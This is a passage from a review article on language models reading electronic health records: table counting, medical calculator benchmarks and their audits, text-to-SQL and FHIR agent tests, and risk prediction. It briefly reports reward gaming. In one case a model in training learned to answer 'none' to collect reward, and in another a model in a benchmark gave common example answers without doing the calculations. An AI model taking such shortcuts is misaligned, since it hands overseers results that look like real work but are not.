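- With *p* = 0.98, it gets 60% of 25-row tables right (0.98²⁵).

An error rate of 1% per row would explain GPT-4o's score on small tables but not on large ones, where the rate must have roughly doubled. The model was probably also losing its place in the list or dropping the running total. The calculation is rough because missing one patient and wrongly including another can cancel out.

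Klang and colleagues conclude that models find adding things up harder than combining several conditions. The row and column results can't show whether this is true, because an extra column gives the model more text to skip without adding a decision to make or a condition to the question.

If the number of decisions per prompt is the problem, showing the model one row at a time and having a program count the yes answers should help. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators* (2026), a study of general tables, found that going row by row worked well for filtering with every model tested. GPT-5, which can take in very long prompts, sometimes did as well or better when given all the rows at once, which also costs less.

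### Letting the model write code

GPT-4o and the two Qwen models were nearly perfect at filtering when they wrote Python. The model only has to translate the question into conditions, and the computer does the counting, which is no harder for 25,000 rows than for 25. Using code in EHRMaster similarly improved results on EHRStruct's calculations.

Klang and colleagues provide less evidence for the code prompt than for the other prompts, because they tested it only on filtering and with 50 tables per model instead of 1,250. A model that fails on 5% of such tables would still get all 50 right about one time in 13.

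Other models did badly, mostly because of formatting. Llama-3.3-70B, the best at filtering with reasoning, returned its code in an invalid format 98% of the time. The testers wanted the Python code inside JSON, a data format in which the quotation marks and line breaks common in Python need special treatment. A program that tolerated formatting errors might have recovered many of these answers. The DeepSeek models also returned invalid formats in 34% to 50% of cases.

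Code can also give a wrong answer without an error message. Klang and colleagues excluded every visit with missing data, but real records have gaps, like the blank potassium result of patient 1042. In pandas, the usual Python library for tables, the test "potassium below 3.5" returns false for a blank. If a program counts the patients without low potassium by counting every false result, it will include her, although her level is unknown. It will make the same mistake for every other blank in the hospital's records.

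*Harnessing Large Language Models for Precision Querying and Retrieval-Augmented Knowledge Extraction* (2026) also had models write pandas code for clinical tables. GPT-4o-mini matched the reference answers more often than locally run models, but the researchers warn against trusting any of the code without checking it.

### Have newer models solved the problem?

The newest models in the Mount Sinai test came out in January 2025. The closest test of later models is *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026), which put whole spreadsheets of private equity investments into the prompt as text and asked each model about 500 questions. Both tests included GPT-4o.

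| Model | Released | Accuracy without extended reasoning | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 54.1% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 57.7% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 66.7% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | – | 82.4% |

Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored less than four points higher than a model 19 months older. With extended reasoning, the gain was 26 points, and GPT-5.2 wrote about 11 times as much text per question. Most of OpenAI's progress on this task therefore came from having the model work through the problem before answering. In the Mount Sinai results, simply asking older models to reason had a similar effect.

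The three best models got 94% of simple lookups right, 84% of filtering questions, 67% of counts and 33% of questions about a median. On the largest file, with 152 companies, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both dropped to 55% even with reasoning, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 82%. These figures probably understate how well the models would count hospital visits. The spreadsheets separate funds with blank rows and headings, and the conversion to text removes the colours and borders that make the divisions easy to see. A model can miscount the companies in a fund because it misjudged where the fund ends, a problem that wouldn't arise in a table with one visit per row.

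*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical data. Models generally read single values reliably, but most did much worse when they had to compare or combine several. Qwen3 in its reasoning mode was one of two exceptions. The problem also seems to return when there is more data. *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026) tested models on collections of social media posts, and all the models made more numerical errors beyond about 500 posts.

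Nobody appears to have published a test of how well late-2026 models read hospital tables without tools. Testers now tend to provide a tool from the start. *SleuthBench* (2026), a data analysis test from September, gave Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and four other models a Python interpreter and kept the table out of the prompt. It justifies this by saying that models are unreliable at basic table operations, but the two studies it cites date from 2024. In EHRStruct, Gemini 2.5 Flash already counted correctly more than 90% of the time, so it would be surprising if the newest models still failed on 25 rows when given time to reason.

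Medical benchmarks have moved in the same direction. One task in *HealthAgentBench* (2026) gives a model up to an hour to calculate clinical quantities from the raw MIMIC-IV tables, and provides 1,020 solved examples it can use to check its units and time windows. In *CodeClinic* (2026), models write reusable code for 63 clinical concepts. These tests also require a model to navigate a database.

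### An earlier test of lookups

Lookups were not always easy. *Evaluating LLM Abilities to Understand Tabular Electronic Health Records* (Lovón-Melgarejo, Mouysset and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models from 2023, Llama2-7B and its medical variant Meditron-7B, on records from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. In the extraction task, the model had to find a fact in one patient's record, such as the main disease and its code. In the retrieval task, it had to identify the patients who fit a description, such as men who had a particular urine test, judging one record at a time.

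Extraction scores were low. With their best prompts, the models scored 32 and 33 on a 0-to-100 measure of how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. Training on the task raised Llama's score to 74. Part of that gain may come from matching the format of the reference answers, which are written as "column name: value". A model not trained on the task loses points if it gives the right value in a sentence.

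Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues conclude that retrieval is harder than extraction. The two tasks use different scoring scales, so their scores can't be compared directly, but the language models can be compared with other methods on each task. On retrieval, which involved ranking patients, the standard keyword search BM25 scored 35 out of 100, while the untrained language models scored 10 and 12. On extraction, these language models beat the other untrained models.

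Results also depended on how the table was turned into text. Llama did best when it first wrote its own description of the record with the question in mind, while Meditron did best with simple template sentences. The best choices of format and content improved results by up to 27% over naive ones. But both models ran in a compressed form and could take in only 4,096 tokens, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

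### A stroke-risk score, step by step

Doctors often need a number that isn't in the record but can be calculated from it with a fixed rule. One example is the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots. The score helps doctors decide who needs a blood thinner.

Suppose patient 1042, still 67, returns for a third stay. Her new codes are I48.91 (atrial fibrillation) and Z86.73 (an earlier stroke or mini-stroke without lasting damage).

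| Item | Possible points | Her record | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 | No code | 0 |
| High blood pressure | 1 | I10, first stay | 1 |
| Age | 1 from 65 to 74, 2 from 75 | 67 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 | E11.9, first and second stays | 1 |
| Earlier stroke, mini-stroke or clot | 2 | Z86.73, third stay | 2 |
| Disease of the arteries | 1 | No code | 0 |
| Female sex | 1 | Female | 1 |
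| **Total** | **9 at most** | | **6** |

To calculate the score correctly, a model has to map the codes to its items, recall the rule (including the double points for stroke) and add seven small numbers. I10 appears only in the first stay, so a model that reads only the latest admission will miss it. Z86.73 is easy to overlook because it sits in a different ICD chapter from the codes for a current stroke.

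The final answer often doesn't show which step failed. A model that answers 5 instead of 6 may have missed the blood pressure code or given the stroke one point rather than two. It may also have correctly applied the European Society of Cardiology's 2024 rule, which dropped the point for female sex. An exact-match test marks the answer wrong in all three cases, although doctors would normally recommend a blood thinner at either score.

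Code execution takes care of the addition. If the tester also supplies the rule, only the mapping is left.

### MedCalc-Bench

*MEDCALC-BENCH* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of such calculations, covers 55 popular calculators from MDCalc, a website that doctors use. It has 1,047 questions, each with a patient note of about 530 words on average. The model has to find the values in free text instead of mapping codes in tables, but recalling the rule and doing the arithmetic are the same as with a structured record. For most formulas, an answer within 5% of the reference counts as right, but point scores and dates have to match exactly.

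GPT-4 got 21% of the questions right when it answered directly, 38% when it reasoned first and 51% when it also saw a worked example for the same calculator. Khandekar and colleagues classified each wrong answer by its first error. When GPT-4 reasoned without an example, it used a wrong rule on 35% of the questions, took a wrong value from the note on 19% and miscalculated on 8%. With the example, wrong rules fell to 20% and miscalculations rose to 16%. More answers now reached the calculation step, so the rise doesn't show that GPT-4 got worse at arithmetic. In one miscalculation, it had to work out LDL cholesterol as 215 − 10 − 385/5, which is 128, but answered 142.

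A later benchmark suggests that finding values in a note isn't the main obstacle. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (Mao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses software to generate questions in Chinese for 709 calculations. Each question lists the values with their labels and units, almost as a table would, so the model has little to search for. Even so, the best model without special training got only 31% right.

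### Two audits of the answers

Both audits of MedCalc-Bench found that low scores partly reflect the test itself. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked the reference answers. The benchmark's builders had used GPT-4 to extract the values from the notes, and medical professionals had reviewed them, but mistakes remained. In one case, GPT-4 apparently entered the haemoglobin value as albumin. Another question applied a sodium correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

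Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro work out each answer five times using only the note, web search and Python. They accepted a new answer if at least four runs agreed, or in some cases if three agreed and a fourth was close. This produced answers for 887 of the 1,047 questions. In 286 cases, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5% or Gemini labelled the question unanswerable, so at least 27% of the original answers are probably wrong.

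Three physicians then recalculated 50 of the most disputed cases, mostly without seeing either answer. The new references agreed with the physicians in 37 cases and the old ones in 10 (20%). That 20% applies only to these disputed cases, not to the whole benchmark. The comparison is also lenient, because a one-point difference counts as agreement for point scores below 20. For example, a CHA₂DS₂-VASc of 5 would pass when the physician found 6.

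Errors in the reference answers lowered the scores of good models. In February 2026, four leading models scored between 62% and 70% against the old reference answers, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones. Some of that rise could come from models interpreting ambiguous notes the same way Gemini does, but the physicians' results suggest that most of it is real.

In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) audited the calculator code in a later, corrected version of the benchmark and counted over 20 errors. One was a misspelling ("liver_diease") that meant patients with liver disease never got the points for it in a widely used illness score. Not every item counted was a plain mistake, since one change replaced a liver score with its newer version.

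Krohn-Grimberghe then gave models the formula along with the question, as a doctor with a calculator would have it. The score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, rose from 52% to 82% on all 1,100 questions. GLM-4.7 scored 85% on a quarter of them, up from 36% without the formulas, so the often-quoted jump from 52% to 85% mixes two models. Both models had access to Python, and GLM-4.6V may have used it even when it wasn't given the formulas. If so, its 30-point gain is the better estimate of how much the formulas helped.

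Krohn-Grimberghe concludes that the benchmark mainly tests exact arithmetic and memory for formulas. That is probably right, but the supplied text also specified which version of a rule the answer key uses, and a doctor who used an equally valid version would have been marked wrong.

GPT-5.2, given web search and other tools, then tried the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V had still got wrong and solved 140. Adding these to GLM-4.6V's correct answers gives 94.7%, or 97.4% if faulty and ambiguous questions also count as right. No single model achieved either figure, and GPT-5.2 would have done so only if it had also solved every question that GLM-4.6V did.

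### Calculators that a model writes once

In October 2026, Zhong, Luo and colleagues reported in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* that a system that separates the steps scored 86.7% on the corrected benchmark. GPT-5.5 looks up the rule for each calculator, writes a Python program for it and tests the program on eight solved examples, with up to four rounds to repair it. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then reads each patient note and fills in the values, and the program calculates the answer. Qwen3-8B scored 69.5% when it had the same training but had to produce the answer itself, without a program.

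Given the correct values, the final programs were right 95% of the time, compared with 74% for the programs that GPT-5.5 wrote without the rule lookup and repairs. Zhong and colleagues didn't test the two steps separately. Some of the gain may come from learning the benchmark's conventions, such as how it rounds, because the examples used for repairs come from the same benchmark.

A simpler approach, giving a general model a Python interpreter, did about as well. Zhong and colleagues cite a score of 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with this setup, a difference of about five questions out of 1,100.

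Zhong and colleagues attribute 80 of the separated system's 146 wrong answers to wrong values from the notes and 66 to the programs. One program looked for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", which contains the shorter word, so it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and gave a steroid dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. It would repeat that mistake for every patient on hydrocortisone, but a programmer could find the error and correct it for all of them with one fix.

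Reading mistakes are harder to fix. In one case, the small model failed to infer that a patient had high cholesterol from a note that mentioned atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The system did best on calculators that use laboratory values and body measurements, which notes usually state outright. A structured record would make those values even easier to find. But it might list atorvastatin without a code for high cholesterol, and then the model would have to make the same inference from the table.

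## Can models find the right entries in a whole record database?

The strongest current models can answer questions from a large hospital database if they are given many solved examples that show how the database stores information. Without such help, the best published score on the main test of FHIR records is 59%, although the newest models apparently haven't been tested on it. Failed searches are hard to notice because they often return a believable answer, such as a count of zero.

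### Three million tokens

In the table-reading tests, someone had already picked out the rows, but a doctor with a question starts from the whole record. In FHIR-AgentBench, by Lee and colleagues, an average record contains about 9,000 resources and takes up 3 million tokens. Pasting all of it into the prompt consistently failed. The main tests limited every model to 32,000 tokens, enough for about 100 resources, or 1% of the record.

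Four-fifths of the questions depend on two resources or fewer, and the rest depend on about 70 on average, with a maximum of 2,257. The same question can require far more resources for one patient than for another, so the number can't be predicted from the wording and the model has to search.

### One question, one query

Suppose a doctor asks how many creatinine tests patient 1042 had during her last hospital stay. A text-to-SQL model could translate this into the following query:

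```
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM laboratory_results
WHERE test = 'Creatinine'
  AND admission = (SELECT admission
                   FROM admissions
                   WHERE patient = 1042
                   ORDER BY admitted DESC
                   LIMIT 1)
```

The part in brackets finds her most recent admission, A2. The rest counts the creatinine results from that admission and returns 2, which is correct. The model can go wrong at each step:

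| Step | Possible mistake | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of table | It searches a table of procedures | 0 |
| Spelling or code | It searches for "creatinine" with a small c | 0 |
| Time window | It leaves out "last" and counts both stays | 4 |
| Join | It also links the diagnoses table, so each result appears once for each of the two diagnoses in A2 | 4 |

Any of these mistakes can happen without an error message, and a doctor could believe an answer of either 0 or 4. The answer alone doesn't show which mistake the model made.

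The correct query also depends on the database. A query that lists drugs must use the `drug` column of the `prescriptions` table in MIMIC-III, but the `drugname` column of the `medication` table in eICU.

### Questions from hospital staff

Gyubok Lee of KAIST, a South Korean university, is first or joint first author of four successive benchmarks in this area, which share many questions. For the first, *EHRSQL*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2022) polled doctors, nurses and administrators at Konyang University Hospital in South Korea on what they would ask a voice assistant that could read the structured records. The 222 valid respondents supplied 1,742 questions and requests.

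The researchers merged duplicates and added variants to produce 230 templates with blanks for the patient, drug or date. Of these, 174 were answerable from the databases. Four graduate students spent five months writing the matching queries for MIMIC-III and eICU. The questions range from a patient's date of birth to the five diagnoses with the lowest four-year survival. Many contain phrases such as "today" or "last month", so the researchers shifted the dates in the records and set the current time to the last minute of 2105. They also added a table of simulated costs, so the answers to the insurance staff's cost questions are fictional.

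The other 56 templates are unanswerable. They include questions about what a drug does, which requires outside knowledge, and about a patient's next appointment, which the database doesn't contain. A reliable system should decline to answer them.

These unanswerable questions were easy to recognise by their style. In *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words of each question, without access to the database. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.955. The unanswerable ones in their training data came from about 16 short templates, typically 17 characters long, while the answerable ones were full questions. A model can therefore do well at declining unanswerable questions without knowing what the database contains.

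### What does a wrong answer cost?

The next benchmark was a competition, which Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling*. It moved the questions to a public sample of 100 MIMIC-IV patients and added unanswerable questions designed to mislead, such as requests for columns that don't exist. Of the 1,167 test questions, 233 were unanswerable.

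The organisers scored each system with a formula that penalises wrong answers:

RS(*c*) = (*R* + *U* − *c* × *W*) / *N*

Here *R* is the number of correct answers, *U* the number of unanswerable questions the system declined, *W* the number of wrong answers and *N* the total number of questions. Any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong. Declining an answerable question scores zero. The penalty *c* reflects how much harm a wrong answer does, and the organisers ranked the teams using *c* = 10.

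Suppose a test has ten questions, two of them unanswerable. A model answers six correctly and one wrongly, declines one answerable question, and declines both unanswerable ones. Without a penalty it scores (6 + 2) / 10, or 80%. With a penalty of *c* = 10 it scores (6 + 2 − 10) / 10, or −20%. A program that declines every question scores 20% whatever the penalty.

Eight teams completed the task. The winning team scored 88.17% without a penalty and 81.32% with *c* = 10. The gap between the two scores is ten times the share of wrong answers, so the team's system gave 8 wrong answers in 1,167. It also declined 130 questions that had answers. At that error rate, it would score higher than a program that declines every question unless a wrong answer did about 100 times as much harm as a right answer did good. The last-placed team gave 849 wrong answers and scored −713% with *c* = 10.

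A hospital might not be able to reproduce the best results. Seven of the eight teams trained their models on the task, and the third-placed team set its threshold for declining to answer according to the share of unanswerable questions in the validation data, which a hospital wouldn't know in advance. The organisers also noted that some fine-tuning on the test questions, with guessed labels, worked well but might not suit live use.

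A general model without this preparation did much worse. Song and colleagues had GPT-4o query the original EHRSQL database as an agent. Only 54% of its answers were correct, and it answered a third of the unanswerable questions instead of declining.

Under the scoring formula, a model with a probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average if it answers. Declining an answerable question scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when *p* is above *c* / (1 + *c*), which is 50% for *c* = 1 and 90% for *c* = 9.

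Song and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate *p* from the agent's queries and their results, and withheld answers when the estimate was below the threshold. At *c* = 1, this raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 24%. At *c* = 9, the estimate exceeded 90% for only three of 2,101 questions, so the system declined almost all of them. It scored 3%, the same as declining every question, but GPT-4o without the classifier had scored −302%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and estimates for a newer model would presumably exceed the threshold more often.

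### Checking a query before it runs

Another safeguard is to have a second model check the query. *SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025) tested this on 4,200 pairs of questions and queries from MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU, in four equal groups. The checker should leave a correct query alone, repair a wrong one, flag an ambiguous question and reject an unanswerable one. In one pair, the question is how many people were admitted to hospital, but the query counts admissions, so it would count patient 1042 twice.

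With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker, the method that was best at repairs fixed 53.8% of the wrong queries and kept 95.9% of the correct ones correct. Whether that helps depends on how good the first model is:

- If 80% of its queries are correct, checking raises the share to 0.80 × 95.9 + 0.20 × 53.8, or 87.5%.
- If 95% are correct, checking lowers the share to 0.95 × 95.9 + 0.05 × 53.8, or 93.8%.

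The break-even point is about 93%, but it may be lower in practice because a better model's mistakes are probably harder to repair. The checkers fixed about half of the wrong table and column names but at most 31% of the errors that required restructuring the query.

Models were worst at noticing ambiguous questions. No method with Gemini 2.5 Flash caught more than 40% of them. For the question "Sodium?", models approved a query that only returned the word "Sodium". On a ward, a colleague would often know from the conversation that the doctor wanted a patient's latest sodium level. SCARE includes no conversation, though Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a follow-up question is often the best way to resolve an ambiguity.

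Some systems write Python instead of SQL. An early one was EHRAgent (Shi et al., 2024), which *EHR-RobustGym* (2026) describes as repeatedly writing and running code to reason across several tables. SQL remains more common because it handles large databases efficiently, but the best agent in FHIR-AgentBench also used Python.

### Searching FHIR records

FHIR-AgentBench has 2,931 questions, which Lee and colleagues took from the 2024 competition and linked to the FHIR version of the same MIMIC-IV sample. They restored the original dates and the irregular spellings of the raw data, such as "LORazepam". They kept only questions about single patients, because fetching the records for groups of patients would have taken up most of the testing time.

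For each question, the benchmark lists the exact resources that contain the answer. This makes it possible to score the search separately from the answer:

- **Precision** is the share of retrieved resources that the question needs.
- **Recall** is the share of needed resources that the agent retrieved.

For the creatinine question about patient 1042, an agent might fetch all six of her laboratory results. Only two are relevant, so its precision is 2/6 (33%) and its recall is 2/2 (100%).

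Lee and colleagues compared five agent designs. In one, the model writes its own FHIR search. In the other four, it names a type of resource, such as observations, and a tool fetches every resource of that type for the patient. Some designs allow only one search, and some let the model run Python code on what it finds. These are the results for OpenAI's o4-mini:

| Design | Precision | Recall | Correct answers |
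|---|---|---|---|
| One search, written by the model | 46% | 43% | 25% |
| One search by type | 41% | 58% | 22% |
| One search by type, with Python | 41% | 58% | 33% |
| Repeated searches by type | 33% | 71% | 20% |
| Repeated searches by type, with Python | 35% | 68% | 50.0% |

With the last design, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B scored between 44% and 47%. All four models date from 2024 or 2025.

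Repeated searches helped o4-mini find more of the right data, but the model needed code to use it. The largest group of questions concerns observations, which include laboratory results and vital signs. With repeated searches, o4-mini answered 0.7% of these questions correctly without Python and 37% with it. The token limit probably explains much of the difference, since code can filter thousands of observations without the model reading them all.

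The best design got only 14% of the drug questions right. In this database, a prescription often points to a separate resource that contains the drug's name. One agent retrieved all the right prescriptions but looked for "famotidine" in an empty field and answered 0 instead of 1.

Knowing standard medical codes can mislead a model. One agent looked for a patient's respiratory rate by searching for 9279-1, the correct LOINC code. The database records respiratory rate under a local code, 220210, so the agent reported that there was no such measurement.

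### When the right answer is "none"

About 24% of the questions in FHIR-AgentBench have an empty answer because the patient has no matching entry. Unlike the unanswerable questions in EHRSQL, they ask for information that the database could contain. Lee and colleagues kept them on purpose, since doctors also ask about things that never happened. The original EHRSQL excluded questions with empty answers.

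On these questions, a failed search can also produce the correct answer. In one example, an agent had to count how often staff recorded a patient's ostomy output. It searched the procedures instead of the observations and answered 0, although the correct number was 68. If the patient had never had an ostomy, the same search would have been marked correct. A program that always answered "none" would score about 24%, higher than two of the five designs. The best agent got 74% of the questions with empty answers right, but only about 43% of the others.

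The search scores have a similar problem. All five designs have 100% precision and recall on the empty questions. By the benchmark's definition, an agent gets that score only if it retrieves nothing, which is hard to believe for tools that fetch every resource of a type. If the scoring program automatically gave full marks on these questions, the best agent's precision on the remaining questions would be about 15%, not 35%.

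Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested in *PatientFlowSynth* whether failed searches can hide other mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna claims about simulated patients, such as that a patient received a vaccine during the last completed visit. They then changed the records so that the evidence supported the same claim, refuted it, was contradictory or was missing. For full marks, the model had to judge the claim correctly, cite exactly the right records and complete any required search.

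FHIR labels a completed visit "finished", and Cuturrufo and colleagues told the model this in half of the runs. The hint raised the share of tasks with full marks from 40.7% to 51.3%. But on claims without evidence, the share of correct judgements fell from 49.2% to 29.3%. Without the hint, the model could miss the visit and answer "insufficient evidence", which happened to be right. Once it found the visit, it could misinterpret the records. The researchers therefore recommend scoring the search, the citations and the judgement separately. *EHR-RobustGym* goes further and requires an agent to support a refusal with evidence from the records.

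### Scores since 2025

Later tests on FHIR-AgentBench used different subsets and tools, so small differences between their results mean little. Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, used 424 of the questions. Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, tested a method in which models write instructions for themselves based on their past mistakes.

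| Model | Source | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Knorr and colleagues | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Knorr and colleagues | 51.9% |
| GLM-5 | Knorr and colleagues | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Knorr and colleagues | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the task | Knorr and colleagues | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Moll and colleagues | 51.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, with learned instructions | Moll and colleagues | 58.2% |

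The jump for Qwen3-8B came from reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly tried questions and received a reward for each correct answer. It first learned to answer "none", the easiest way to earn a reward, and only later learned to find data. Knorr and colleagues conclude that it learned the conventions of this particular server. It may therefore need new training at a hospital that stores its data differently. Moll and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave gpt-oss-120b instructions learned on other benchmarks. Its score fell to between 46% and 48%, partly because those benchmarks use a different format for calling tools.

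No model scored above 42% on *FHIRPath-QA* (2026), a separate test, but the models it compared, such as o4-mini, are also old. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) reran 100 FHIR-AgentBench questions with five kinds of fault in the search tools. GPT-OSS answered correctly in 133 of the 500 faulty runs, and in 175 when it had instructions for dealing with faults. Adding a protective layer of software raised this to 187, which wasn't a clear improvement on the instructions alone.

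The best evidence on the newest models comes from *HealthAgentBench*, in which agents calculate clinical quantities from the raw MIMIC-IV tables. Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 51 questions correctly, whether it received them in five batches or all at once. The older Claude Opus 5 got 48 right in batches but only 27 when it received them all at once. In that run it never wrote the code for 24 of the calculations and instead gave the most common answers from the solved examples.

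Opus 5.5 used those examples to work out the conventions behind the reference answers, which the agents in FHIR-AgentBench often got wrong. When the conventions are available, finding and combining entries no longer seems to be a serious obstacle for the best models. Searching without a specific question is still harder. When agents had to find planted errors in eight tables with over 800,000 rows in total, Opus 5.5 did best but passed only four of eight tasks.

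### Do these tests favour questions that suit SQL?

A question from the EHRSQL poll counted as answerable only if someone could write a SQL query for it. "Is she getting better?" and "Why did they stop her metformin?" don't qualify, although a doctor may well need to know. The poll's instructions discouraged such questions by giving examples of what not to ask, including vague questions, questions that need outside knowledge and questions about the reasons for a decision. Of the 230 templates, 174 were answerable, but this doesn't show that a database can answer three-quarters of what staff want to know.

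Lee and colleagues gave these examples to show what a machine can and can't answer. They defend the benchmark mainly by pointing out that its questions come from hospital staff, which is a fair defence because earlier sets relied on questions generated by rules. Their later work partly addresses the narrow selection. SCARE adds ambiguous questions, and the plans for FHIR-AgentBench include questions about groups of patients and questions for which no data exist. But the ambiguous and unanswerable questions only test whether a model can tell when it can't answer. The reason for stopping metformin may be in the doctors' notes, which these tests leave out but some deployed assistants also search.

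Basing the questions on SQL also affects which answers count as correct. The students who wrote the EHRSQL queries had to make many assumptions about what staff meant. In one FHIR-AgentBench question, the agent had to count how often a patient "came to the hospital" in the past year. It answered 2, but the reference answer is 1 because one visit was an outpatient appointment. Many doctors would have counted both. Some of the 50% of answers that the best agent got wrong may therefore reflect reasonable readings of the question, though that doesn't explain finding 0 ostomy records instead of 68.

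## How well do models predict death, readmission and disease from coded records?

When a hospital has thousands of past patients with known outcomes, a conventional program trained on them usually predicts better than a language model that just reads the record and answers. Language models do relatively better when few outcomes are known, when the hospital's codes were not in the conventional program's training data, or when doctors' notes are also available. The published comparisons need careful reading because in some of them the models "predict" something that has already happened.

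### Setting up a prediction

A prediction task needs an index time, the moment at which the model must answer. The observation window is the stretch of the record before that moment that the model may use. The outcome window is the later period in which the event counts. Chandak, Kondas and colleagues (2026), in *EveryQuery*, write tasks in roughly this form and also allow conditions on what happens in between. Here is the readmission question for patient 1042:

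| Part of the task | Patient 1042 |
|---|---|
| Index time | Discharge from A1, 6 March 2024 at 11:00 |
| Observation window | All entries up to that moment |
| Outcome window | The next 30 days, until 5 April at 11:00 |
| Event | A new hospital admission |
| Condition | She left hospital alive |
| Output | A probability, such as 0.31 |
| Reference answer | Yes (she returned on 28 March) |

Tasks with the same name can differ in all of these parts. EHRStruct's question about dying "during the simulation" has no outcome window. *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues, 2026) predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) predicts the same outcome but sets the index time at discharge and gives the models measurements from the whole stay. If the patient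 died, those measurements can include the last blood pressure before death. The paper labels this task retrospective, and its scores for death are weak evidence of how early a model could warn a doctor.

### The right order with the wrong probabilities

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% should have the event. Suppose two models sort 1,000 discharged patients into the same three groups but give them different risks of readmission:

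| Patients | Risk from model A | Risk from model B | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2% | 4% | 12 (2%) |
| 300 | 10% | 20% | 30 (10%) |
| 100 | 40% | 80% | 40 (40%) |

Both models have an AUROC of 0.81, because AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked by risk. But model A predicts 82 readmissions, which is correct, and model B predicts 164. If the hospital sends a nurse to every patient with a predicted risk above 15%, it makes 100 home visits using model A and 400 using model B.

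Language models may well behave like model B. Zhu and colleagues had five clinicians review 100 randomly chosen predictions of death or readmission by their best language models, half based on tables and half on notes. By the counts in their error analysis, the models classed 75 of the 100 patients as positive, but only 15 of those 75 had the event. If the cut-off was a risk of 50%, a calibrated model would have been right about more than half of them. The models missed only one patient who had the event, so almost all their errors came from classing too many patients as high-risk.

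A hospital could correct model B by halving its predicted risks, but it would need outcome data from its own patients to know that halving was right. With enough of that data, it could train a conventional model instead.

### Why can a high AUROC mislead for rare diseases?

Suppose a test catches 80% of cases and correctly clears 90% of everyone else. Among 10,000 patients, the share of its alarms that are right depends heavily on how common the disease is:

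| Patients with the disease | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 990 | 7% |

AUROC would be the same in both rows because it doesn't depend on how many patients have the disease. Researchers therefore often also report the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is another name for sensitivity. Random guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of patients with the disease, so 0.12 is poor for a common condition but well above chance for a rare one.

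One model can have a higher AUROC than another but a lower AUPRC. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) compared models for predicting new diagnoses of lupus, which occurred in 2.6% of patients. A pipeline of language models had an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.70 for a model that only counts codes, but the counting model had the higher AUPRC, 0.12 against 0.09. The counting model ranked patients worse overall but apparently placed a few more true cases near the top of its list, where a doctor would look first. However, the test set contains at most 20 lupus cases, so two or three patients could have determined which model scored higher. When Gao and colleagues repeated the test with each patient's latest hospital visit instead of the earliest, the pipeline scored higher on both measures.

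### Asking, fine-tuning and embedding

Researchers use language models for prediction in three ways:

- **Asking.** The model reads the record as text and gives a risk or an answer. It needs no training on past patients.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers train the model further on records with known outcomes.
- **Embedding.** The model turns the text of each record into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. A much simpler program, usually logistic regression, learns from past patients how to weight those numbers and convert their sum into a probability.

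*Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, by Hegselmann and colleagues, covers death, readmission and disease. It applies two related 8-billion-parameter models to the 15 prediction tasks in EHRSHOT, the Stanford collection. The tasks include predicting a long hospital stay, low blood sugar, a first diagnosis of pancreatic cancer and findings on a chest X-ray.

| Use of the language model | Examples with known outcomes | Average AUROC |
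|---|---|---|
| Asking | None | 0.61 |
| Asking, with examples in the prompt | 2 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning | 128 with and 128 without the outcome | 0.72 |
| Embedding | 128 with and 128 without the outcome | 0.73 |
| Embedding | All available | 0.77 |

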